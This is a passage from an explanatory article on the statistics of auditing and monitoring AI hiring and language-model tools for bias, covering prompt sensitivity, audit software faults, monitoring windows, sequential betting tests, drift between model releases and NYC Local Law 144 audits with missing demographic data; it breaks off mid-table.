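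It is tempting to conclude that a flip rate (the share of decisions that change when the description changes) shows bias if it is above the floor and fairness if it isn't. The algebra does not support the second half of this. Let *p* be the probability that the model prescribes an opioid under one description and *q* the probability under the other. With one run of each, the chance that the two decisions differ is:

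*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The terms 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are the floors for the two descriptions. The flip rate exceeds the average of these floors by only the square of the difference in treatment, (*p* − *q*)². If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4, the average floor is 0.45 and the flip rate is 0.46, so a difference of ten percentage points in treatment raises the flip rate by one percentage point.

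An auditor who measures only one of the two floors can find a flip rate below it even when the description has a real effect. For example, if *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.8, the floor under the first description is 0.42 and the flip rate is 0.38.

Counting flips by direction is much more informative. Suppose an auditor tests 400 patients and 40 decisions flip, which could easily be the floor. If the patient described as Black loses the painkiller in 30 of those cases and gains it in 10, the split is hard to attribute to chance. If the description made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 audits. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this kind of test and want auditors to report every flip rate next to the floors for the same decision under both descriptions. A directional test can still miss effects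 that harm some patients and help others, because these cancel out. Detecting them requires repeated runs for each patient.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

Repeating a prompt averages out the model's random variation, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the wording matters by auditing one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways.

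The researchers asked the model to write about Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women working or seeking work as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. They used four types of prompt, which asked for a description of a job applicant, a short story, a bullet-point summary of a workplace incident, or a personnel memo assessing a candidate. Each type had five wordings. The researchers ran every combination five times at each of two randomness settings, which produced 3,200 texts.

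A program then marked a text as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve words, including "submissive", "aggressive", "emotional" and "traditional". The table gives the share of texts marked, with each figure based on 200 texts.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
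| Story | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.185 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Workplace incident | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| Personnel memo | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Suppose an auditor flags any group whose rate exceeds 5%. All four groups would be flagged with story prompts and none with memo prompts, so two auditors using different prompts could apply the same rule correctly to the same model and publish opposite verdicts. The group with the highest rate can also change, from Christian men in the job descriptions to Muslim men in the other three prompt families.

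The highest memo rate, 0.04, is 8 texts out of 200, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. The highest job-applicant rate, 0.065, is 13 texts, with an interval from about 4% to 11%. Both intervals include the alarm line, so both results would be inconclusive under the three-verdict rule, and the two families may not differ at all. The story rate of 0.23 has an interval from about 18% to 29%, which is clearly above both the line and the memo rate. All three intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the 200 texts are repeat runs of the same prompt. In a separate check, Vladimirova and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, and the highest group rate still varied between 9.4% and 12.5%.

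The alarm also measures how common the words are rather than how much their use differs between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 9.5 points for stories and 11.5 points for workplace incidents, so an auditor concerned about unequal treatment might worry more about the incidents. Words such as "quiet" and "emotional", both on the list, can describe a character in a story without stereotyping anyone. The stories were also about 30% longer than the memos, which gave the words more chances to appear. The high story rate therefore partly reflects the genre, and human readers would have to judge how much.

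A single family of prompts still can't support a verdict on a general-purpose model, because no one family is the right one. An auditor who knows how people will use a model can choose prompts to match. A personnel department that wants memos, for example, has little reason to care about stories. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to disclose such choices on a "Fairness Card" so that readers can see what a verdict depends on.

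The paper also describes a smaller test of a model from the French company Mistral. The prompt asked the model to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which was an assistant, and included a clue about hobbies meant to favour Elena. At low randomness, the model chose Elena in 50% of runs and Philippe in 26%. At higher randomness, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Elena's advantage disappeared, and an auditor who had tried only one setting would not have known that it depended on the setting. Vladimirova and colleagues say the verdict flipped, which overstates the second result, since Philippe led by only one answer out of 50.

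### Faults in the audit's own software

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a program that measures the wrong thing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented five kinds of fault they found in their own software while checking five safety benchmarks, including two on social bias. They edited the benchmarks' questions and measured how a model's score changed. Cosmetic edits, such as a change of layout, should have little effect on the score, while edits that reverse a question's meaning should usually have a large one.

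| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| The edit never reached the model | One part of the software changed the answer labels, but the scoring program built its prompts without them. On two benchmarks, every edit of this type did nothing. |
| The software could not read the answers | It understood only 44% of one model's free-text answers and counted the rest as wrong. |
| The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules | A model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences for detecting stereotypes. This looked like excellent fairness, but the software had counted the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. |
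| The error bars ignored pairing | The software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with its original. |
| The number had two opposite meanings | On BBQ, another bias benchmark, swapping the demographic groups did not change one model's score at all. The model could have been perfectly fair, or the test could have failed to work on it. |

Li and colleagues introduced another scoring fault while repairing the scoring for a benchmark on toxic language. The rewritten program searched for the words it needed among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually didn't find them, and fell back on a default answer. The output looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

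They propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit:

1. The edits reach the text that the scoring program uses, and the program can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model clearly beats guesswork on the unedited questions.
3. Cosmetic edits move the score enough to serve as a yardstick for the other edits.
4. The error bars keep each question together with its edited versions.
5. The auditor states whether a good model's answers should change or stay the same.
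6. After every repair, someone inspects the program's output and adds a test that would catch the old fault.

The second check would have helped with the BBQ result. The model had answered 34% of the unedited three-option questions correctly, which is barely better than guessing, so its steady score was not good evidence of fairness. The third check revealed a misleading ratio. One model appeared to respond 85 times as strongly to meaningful edits as to cosmetic ones, mainly because it barely responded to the cosmetic ones.

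Li and colleagues applied the six checks to ten combinations of model and benchmark. None could have passed all six, because the last two were still proposals. Two passed the checks then in force, two failed a numerical check, three relied on unvalidated scoring, and three were unsuitable for the method. Repairing the software had changed the verdict for seven of the ten.

The study covered two small models, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it can't show how common these faults are elsewhere. But a larger sample would not have changed the 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, only narrowed the interval around it. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of the faults they find, with the figures before and after each repair.

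## Monitoring over time: what one window can and cannot show

The March audit covered one batch of applicants. An employer that uses a screening tool all year makes new decisions every week, and the applicants, the jobs and the software can all change. Monitoring repeats the measurement as decisions arrive, so that someone notices if a disparity develops. Each result comes from a monitoring window, which is a period of time or a batch of decisions. People often mistake one window's figure for a fixed property of the system.

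### How a monitor works

A monitor is a program that repeatedly takes in new decisions, selects those in the current window, calculates a metric for each group, and raises an alarm if the metric meets a condition someone has set.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the user writes the condition for an alarm as a short formula. For selection rates, the condition would be that the women's and men's rates differ by more than a tolerance ε. The user also chooses whether the rates cover the system's whole history or a sliding window, such as the last 30 days. The tool then plots the rates as the data come in and marks each alarm with a red bar.

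The choice of window can greatly change the gap a monitor shows. Suppose a tool treats women and men equally for 10,000 decisions, and then a gap of 20 percentage points opens. After another 1,000 decisions, a monitor that uses the whole history will show a gap of less than 2 points, provided the mix of women and men stays the same. A window covering only the last 1,000 decisions will show the full 20 points. But short windows contain fewer people, so their figures vary more by chance.

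FairMon can make its estimates for small groups more stable by including a starting value in the calculation. An older version of one of its formulas began as if 50 out of 100 people in each group had already received the result being counted. If a monitor started that way and 2 of the first 20 women advanced, it would calculate their selection rate as 52/120, or 0.43, when the real figure is 0.10. The starting value prevents false alarms based on a handful of people, but it can also hide a real gap in a small group for a long time.

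What monitoring detects also depends on the rule for raising an alarm. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a cumulative-sum rule, which adds up the amounts by which a disparity exceeds a limit, here 0.1, and raises an alarm once the total is large enough. The researchers applied a fairness correction to 21 combinations of model and dataset, then simulated a gradual worsening. Nine combinations set off the alarm almost at once, because the correction had never brought them under the limit. Five set it off seven or eight steps into the worsening, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the disparity rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long enough to reach the required total. A simpler rule that reacts to any crossing would have caught it, but would also raise more false alarms from noise.

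### FairMon on court records and app moderation

Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on the COMPAS records. The monitor tracked how often COMPAS had given a high score to people who reoffended within two years. It raised an alarm when the rates for any two groups differed by more than 0.1, which happened several times. The researchers were mainly testing ease of use, and the formula took 13 lines, compared with 30 in their earlier system.

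The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each moderation decision. For their other test, which used newer data, Baumeister and colleagues took the Google Play Store's filings for December 2025 and calculated the daily share of moderated content in each language that had been handled automatically. For Italian and English the share stayed above 90% all month. For German it often fell below 80%, but it came close to 100% at weekends.

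A correct audit of Sunday 7 December alone would have found little difference between the languages, while a correct audit of a weekday could have found a gap of more than ten points. The weekly pattern may reflect the working hours of German-speaking moderators, though the study did not test this. A high rate of automation also doesn't show that the decisions were worse. The paper's appendix prints a COMPAS formula instead of the one for languages, so readers can't check exactly how the program calculated the shares.

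### What a window holds fixed

A monitoring window fixes many conditions that nobody chose, such as the day of the week and, most obviously, who applied. A March window might contain many recent graduates, and a September window many people who have just lost jobs. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports racial gaps in loan approvals of between 0.01 and 0.03 across test years, with the largest swings in 2020–2021, when the data included a simulated recession. The design of the scoring model stayed the same throughout.

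Results from one window also depend on which jobs were on offer, and therefore on how hard it was to get through. They depend on the version of the model, which a vendor may update without telling the employer, and on how many decisions go through the system and by what route. If an employer sends referred candidates straight to interview for a month, the tool screens a different pool of people even though the same people apply.

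Finally, many outcomes are still unknown when the window closes, so an auditor can't yet calculate error rates. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for outcomes the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine. In the COMPAS test, an auditor using any window could not calculate a complete error rate for people scored in the previous two years.

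Without outcome data, companies often monitor the inputs instead, looking for changes in who applies or in how the scores are spread. Solozobov tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions by adding artificial changes to the data. The monitor caught every change in the mix of transactions. It missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same, and no method that uses only the inputs could have caught them. In hiring, the equivalent would be applicants whose résumés look like last year's but whose qualifications no longer predict performance in the same way. The experiment concerned fraud and did not measure disparities, but the same limit applies to monitoring disparities. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes monitoring fairness without outcome data as very difficult, and notes that several theorems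 limit what it can achieve.

### When pooling changes the answer

Suppose an employer monitors a screening tool over two windows, with these results.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Window 2 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 210 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

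The selection rates are equal in each window, yet over the whole period women were less than half as likely as men to be selected. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. Most of the men applied when half of all applicants got through, and most of the women applied when only a tenth did. The pooled rates are averages of 0.5 and 0.1 with different weights:

men: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

women: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

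Giving both groups the same weights, whatever they are, brings the ratio back to 1. Statisticians call this kind of conflict Simpson's paradox. More data would not resolve it, because the same pattern with a hundred times as many applicants would give the same three ratios.

The right ratio depends on the target population and the question, so no single number measures the system's fairness. The ratios within each window are relevant to whether the tool treats women and men alike when they apply at the same time, while the ratio of 0.43 is relevant to the chances of everyone who applied during the period.

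A vendor would prefer the first reading, and has a good case for it if women applied late for reasons unrelated to the employer. The case is much weaker if the employer advertised the early vacancies mainly to men. It is weaker still if the two windows are really two kinds of job and the vendor's own software steered women towards the one with fewer places. The split between windows is then part of how the system treats women, and an analysis that holds it constant removes what it should measure.

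Pooling windows can also hide a disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 140 of 400 women are selected in one window, and 100 of 400 men and 10 of 100 women in the next. The ratios of the women's selection rate to the men's are 0.7 and 0.4, both well below the four-fifths threshold, but the pooled rate is 0.3 for each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.

Pooling is still sometimes the right choice. Chance could easily explain the March gap. But if the same figures came up every month for a year, an auditor who tested each month separately would find no statistically significant gap in any of them. The pooled figures would be 480 of 1,200 women and 600 of 1,200 men selected, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a million tries. Pooling works well here because the mix of applicants and the overall selection rate stayed the same. An auditor can check both before pooling, and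 should publish the separate figures either way.

If the ratio falls to 0.6 in June, the people who applied that month did have unequal chances, and some of them may have a legitimate complaint. But the figure could come from a small sample, an unusual vacancy or a faulty update that the vendor has since withdrawn. Neither that figure nor a ratio of 1 in May establishes whether the tool is biased in general.

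### Looking every month

Monitoring also involves repeated tests, and each one can produce a false alarm. If a tool treats both groups equally and an auditor runs an independent test each month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% over a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95% over five years. If the monitoring windows overlap, the tests are no longer independent and the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

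The same arithmetic can work in a vendor's favour. Under the three-verdict rule in the previous section, a system whose disparity equals the tolerance has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing. A vendor that tests such a system every month, planning to publish the first pass, has up to a 46% chance of getting one within a year.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. If the auditor knows there will be twelve tests, dividing 5% by 12 keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. If monitoring has no fixed end, the auditor can halve the threshold with each test, using 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. By the twelfth month, the evidence has to be so strong that a fair system would produce it only about once in 82,000 tries. A disparity that begins late in the year could then go unnoticed for a long time.

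### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every decision. Imagine a sceptic who bets play money on the tool's results. If the tool treats both groups equally, the bets are fair and the sceptic has no dependable way to get rich. Getting rich is therefore evidence of a disparity. For a hiring tool, the test runs as follows:

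1. Start with a wealth of 1 and decide on an acceptable chance of a false alarm, α, such as 5%.
2. Before seeing the next results, choose a stake λ between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the tool favours men, and a negative one that it favours women.
3. Take the next man and the next woman. Score each as 1 if they advance and 0 if they don't, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (man's score − woman's score).
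4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%, declare a disparity and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% when only the man in a pair advances and shrinks by 20% when only the woman does. It stays the same if both advance or neither does. If only the man advanced in the first pair, both in the second, only the woman in the third and only the man in the fourth, the wealth would start at 1, rise to 1.2, stay there, fall to 0.96 and rise to about 1.15.

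When the two groups have equal selection rates, the expected wealth after each bet is the same as the wealth before it. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that any such quantity that starts at 1 and can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every pair, stop at any time or carry on for years, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

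At the March selection rates, 100 typical pairs would include 30 in which only the man advanced and 20 in which only the woman did. With a stake of 0.2, the wealth would be 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 2.7, well short of 20. The test would need about 300 pairs to reach 20.

The stake has to suit the size of the gap. With a stake of 0.5, the same 100 pairs would leave the sceptic with only 0.18, even though the bet was on the right side. A badly chosen stake does not cause extra false alarms, but it can keep the test from detecting a real disparity. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the stake after each pair, based on the results so far. Even then, halving the gap makes the expected wait slightly more than four times as long.

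To allow for a tolerance, the auditor plays two games, one for each direction of disparity, and in each subtracts the tolerance from the difference in scores. The auditor declares the disparity too large once either game reaches 40, instead of 20.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated batch tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Uncorrected batch tests gave far too many false alarms, and those with the halving correction were usually slower than betting to find a real disparity. When the researchers swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 steps, the corrected batch tests also sometimes exceeded their permitted false-alarm rate, while betting stayed within it. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related method for monthly checks on credit-risk models.

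If the sceptic's wealth stays low, that does not show the tool is fair, because the sceptic may have bet poorly or the sample may be too small. To pass, the tool still needs an interval inside the tolerance.

The test also compares people who apply at about the same time. In the two-window example, it would raise an alarm only by chance, because the rates were equal within each window. An auditor who cares about the pooled ratio of 0.43 would need a different test.

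### Correct at each moment or over the whole run

Many monitors report a running confidence interval for the disparity. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "95% confidence" for such an interval. A *pointwise sound* monitor has a 95% chance of being correct at any one moment picked in advance. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a 95% chance of being correct throughout the entire run, with no wrong interval at any moment.

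Both kinds of monitor produce a similar-looking band on a chart, so the difference is easy to overlook. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a pointwise monitor that runs indefinitely will almost certainly be wrong at least once. It is good enough for a report due on a fixed date, but someone who watches the chart and plans to act the first time the band leaves the tolerance needs a uniform monitor.

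That protection requires wider intervals. With the simpler of the methods Henzinger and colleagues describe, the uniform interval is about 2.5 times as wide as the pointwise one after 10,000 observations. Their more refined method, for simpler systems, narrows the difference considerably.

### What the guarantees assume about change

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about how the system and the population behave over time. Cano and colleagues show that without such assumptions, a monitor can compute exactly what has happened so far, since that only requires counting, but cannot determine what the long-run average will be. They imagine a coin that always lands tails up to some unknown point and always lands heads after it. Before that point, its record is identical to that of a coin that will always land tails. A tool that has treated 10,000 applicants equally could likewise stop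 doing so at the next update.

A long-run average may not even exist. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a sequence of alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the last. Its running average swings between one third and two thirds forever.

An average can also hide bias that is present in every individual case. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, heads and tails even out. If they pick one at the start and keep it, heads and tails are still equally likely before the pick, but every run is heavily biased. Similarly, if a vendor's product favoured men at half of its clients and women at the other half, the average disparity across clients would be close to zero, but the product would be biased at every client.

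Henzinger and colleagues rely on strong assumptions to give firm guarantees about long-run behaviour. In their lending example, they assume that the bank's criteria never change, that the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and that the auditor knows an upper limit on how long the effects of the system's starting point last. Even then, the monitor would need about a trillion observations to estimate the difference in approval rates with a margin of error of 0.1. Each update takes only a few hundredths of a millisecond, but no bank makes a trillion loan decisions. The number is so large mainly because the limit on the settling time is very cautious, and the researchers expect better limits to reduce it a lot. They also have monitors that need far less data for systems whose workings are fully visible.

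The betting test assumes less. Selection rates and the model itself can change without causing extra false alarms, as long as the two groups' rates stay equal. Chugg and colleagues guarantee that the test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open. They give no such guarantee for a gap that later closes, although the test will usually detect one that lasts long enough. An alarm is evidence that the rates differed at some point, possibly two model versions ago, but it doesn't show when.

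### Comparing disparities after an update

A vendor that updates its model may want to say that the update reduced a disparity. Comparing the old model's results from March with the new model's from June can't establish this, because the applicants also changed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study a better design, in which the auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same people in each period. The auditor measures the size of each model's gap between the groups, regardless of which group is ahead, and subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's. The auditor then averages these differences across periods. A negative average means that updating reduced the disparity.

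This design can underestimate how much an update widens the gap between groups. Even if the frozen model has no gap, chance will make one group look slightly better in some samples and the other in others. Because the calculation ignores direction, these errors add up instead of cancelling out, so the frozen model looks more unequal than it is. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the update increases the gap by 5 percentage points, but with 500 relevant people per period in one group and 2,000 in the other, the expected estimate is an increase of only about 3. Averaging ten periods makes the estimate steadier, but its expected value is still about 3.

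The method for calculating the interval matters too. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits in which they could work out the true change, and counted a change as real only if it exceeded half a percentage point. For each audit, they calculated a standard interval by drawing 10,000 new samples from its data, then flipped that interval around the estimate to get an alternative. Both intervals used the same data and had the same width.

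| | Standard interval | Flipped interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that the update had reduced the disparity when it had not. A vendor that tried both methods and preferred the one with more definite answers would get many more correct results, but about one in ten of its definite results would be wrong. Neither method was better in every setting, and the simulations used only simple models, so the study doesn't identify a method that auditors should always use. It does give buyers a reason to ask which method a vendor used and whether the vendor chose it before seeing the results.

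Even a real reduction in a gap may not be an improvement, because a gap also narrows if the group that was doing better starts to do worse. Ceross and Zhu also ran a comparison on US census records, using models that predicted employment. Updating the models narrowed the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, yet the rate for Black people rose. When the researchers kept the same predictions but weighted the records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.5 points.

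Ceross and Zhu recommend that an audit of this kind report:

- the exact comparison, including the periods, the population and the weights
- how the auditor sampled people and obtained the outcomes
- the interval and the reasons for trusting it
- the margin, fixed in advance, and the verdict
- each group's own results under both versions

### How far scores move between releases

Customers often can't run this comparison because the vendor no longer offers the old model. They may then assume that the published scores for one version still apply to the next. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on four families of openly available language models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It covered three successive releases from each family, or eight transitions from one release to the next. Every release was scored on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks,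 two on fairness, two on safety and one on truthfulness.

Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between releases. In a simulation where the models did not change, noise alone produced an average change of 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes between releases, 19 were declines. On the bias benchmark BBQ, Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43% over three releases, so using the second release's score to predict the third's would have overestimated it by about 22 points.

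Fairness scores were the most volatile, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points between releases, compared with 11.7 for truthfulness and 7.5 for safety. The difference between fairness and truthfulness is small, and eight transitions are too few to give it much weight. The models were also small, and four of the five benchmarks were modified versions of the originals. The scores mostly measure correct answers, so an 8-point change in a score does not mean that a disparity between groups changed by 8 points.

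Fan and colleagues conclude that a score applies only to the release that was tested, and that a new release needs a new test if the vendor has changed the model's weights, size, training recipe or text processing. The evidence supports this modest conclusion well. They do not recommend a fixed schedule, such as every six months, because they studied releases, not the passage of time. A yearly audit like the one New York City requires could miss several releases.

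### Wording a window result

A valid statement about one window names everything that the window held fixed. For window 1 in the earlier example, with invented details, it might read:

> Between 1 and 31 March 2027, 400 men and 100 women applied for the company's US sales jobs and stated their sex. Version 3.1 of the screening tool selected 50% of each group. The impact ratio was 1.00. Its 90% interval, 0.83 to 1.20, is within the tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25 that the company set in January.

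This evidence doesn't support the claim that "the tool has an impact ratio of 1" or that "monitoring confirms that the tool is fair". It also doesn't support "the tool continues to meet the four-fifths rule", because one window can't show that anything continues. The ratio in window 2 is also 1.00, but so few people got through that the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.74, which makes the result inconclusive.

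To make a claim about a longer past period, the company needs results for all of it, including the unfavorable months. It should state how it weighted the monitoring windows and report each window's figures next to the pooled one. If it checked the results as they came in and could have stopped at any time, it needs a statistical method that stays valid under repeated checks. It can't make claims about error rates until the outcomes are known.

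A claim about the future needs an argument that the coming months will resemble the ones already measured. The company can support that argument by showing that the disparity stayed within the tolerance through changes in season, vacancies and applicants, and by committing to test again before it uses a new version or hires for a new kind of job. The claim should lapse if the company does either without repeating the test.

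Finally, the company should say how many windows it examined. A reader who sees only the result for March can't tell whether March was the only month tested or the best of twelve.

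## Accounting for people and data missing from the audit

An impact ratio can include only applicants whose group the auditor knows. The tool also assesses people who leave the sex or race field blank or are never asked. New York City offers unusually good public evidence on how much these omissions matter, because its Local Law 144 makes employers publish bias audits of their hiring tools and state how many applicants the calculations leave out.

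### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

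The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. The published summary must give each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its impact ratio, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

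Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. But it might be breaking other laws against discrimination, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces locally.

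### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

The records were hard to follow over time. Some companies had erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report for 2024. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it, and in 62% they could not find the job involved. Without a version number for the tool, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor had changed the tool.

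In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other cases showed no clear pattern.

Chance alone can produce low ratios, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each of the 14 combined groups has 100 applicants and everyone has the same 50% chance of advancing, the unluckiest group's rate will typically be about 0.7 times the luckiest group's. The lowest ratio tends to be even lower when groups are smaller. In one of the city's invented examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because only 3 of 12 scored above the median.

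To calculate the ratio, auditors should divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. One auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data, then reported ratios for smaller groups that had higher rates. For two tools that looked for signs of cheating, being "selected" was bad for the applicant, so a higher ratio meant a worse result for the group.

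### How far missing applicants could move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Let *n* be the number of known applicants in a group, *s* the number of them who advanced, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes, in which none of them or all of them advanced:

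*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the March audit, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, for a ratio of 0.8. Suppose that another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's true rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, if none of them advanced, and as high as 90/150, or 0.60, if they all did. With the men's rate at 0.5, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the audit would not show whether women advanced less often than men or more often.

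The calculation holds the top group's rate fixed, but some of the missing applicants may be men. Trying every possible split of these applicants widens the range to between 0.52 and 1.30.

The same method works on the city's main example, in which a résumé-screening tool assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. Among the others, 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men advanced, so the women's reported ratio is 0.98. If all 250 were women, the ratio could be anything from 0.81 to 1.17, depending on how many of them advanced, so it would still be above four-fifths. Only 41 applicants were Native American or Alaska Native, and 18 of them advanced, for a reported ratio of 0.85. If all 250 belonged to that group, its ratio could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78. These 250 people are about 9% of everyone the tool assessed, enough to make a small group's ratio meaningless in the worst case.

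Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that missing applicants are split among the groups in the same proportions as known ones. In the example with 100 women and 100 men, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would then be women, and the range would shrink to 0.64–1.04. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8.

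The researchers think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. The milder one is more plausible for an audit as a whole. Fifty missing people can't all be Black and also all be Asian, so the lower bounds behind the 70% can't all be the true values at once. But the milder assumption fails if members of one group are more reluctant to state their race, and the researchers read earlier work as suggesting that people who withhold such information differ from those who give it. For a group with good reason to fear discrimination, the wider range may be safer.

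Both percentages also assume that either all or none of a group's missing members advanced, which is unlikely. Both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as reported. They indicate how many ratios are in doubt because of missing data, but they don't estimate how many tools fall short of four-fifths.

An employer can narrow this range because it knows which of the missing applicants advanced, even if it doesn't know their sex. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate for these applicants and use it in this way. Suppose 22 of the 50 advanced. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.83, close to the reported figure. But the 22 could all be men and the other 28 all women, which would put the ratio back at 0.53. The selection rate narrows the range much more if the auditor also has some reason to believe that the missing women and men advanced at about the same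 rate.

Another way to fill the gap is to guess people's sex or race from their names, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids this in these audits. One argument for the ban is that such guesses can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. With the ban, though, the range stays wide unless more applicants volunteer the information.

### What to disclose when group labels are incomplete

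Developers who adjust a model to reduce a disparity usually need to know people's race or sex. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested what happens when some of those labels are missing. The audit compared an ordinary model with four adjusted ones and recommended whichever did best under a fixed rule. The models predicted outcomes such as income and employment from US census records.

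Hiding labels changed the audit's recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it more often, 54% of the time. The reruns also drew different samples of records, so the 54% reflects both sampling and the software's randomness. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed 60% of the time. That figure includes switches between identical models, because without labels three of the five candidates became the same model under different names. Counting the three as one lowered the figure to 44%.

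Missing labels could still be harmful in a hiring audit. Tomar hid labels only from the adjustments and used the full set to measure disparities. New York's audits measure disparities without the missing labels, so the reassuring comparison with reruns does not apply to them.

The advice on disclosure carries over better. Tomar proposes that an audit report contain nine items, grouped under three questions.

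| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
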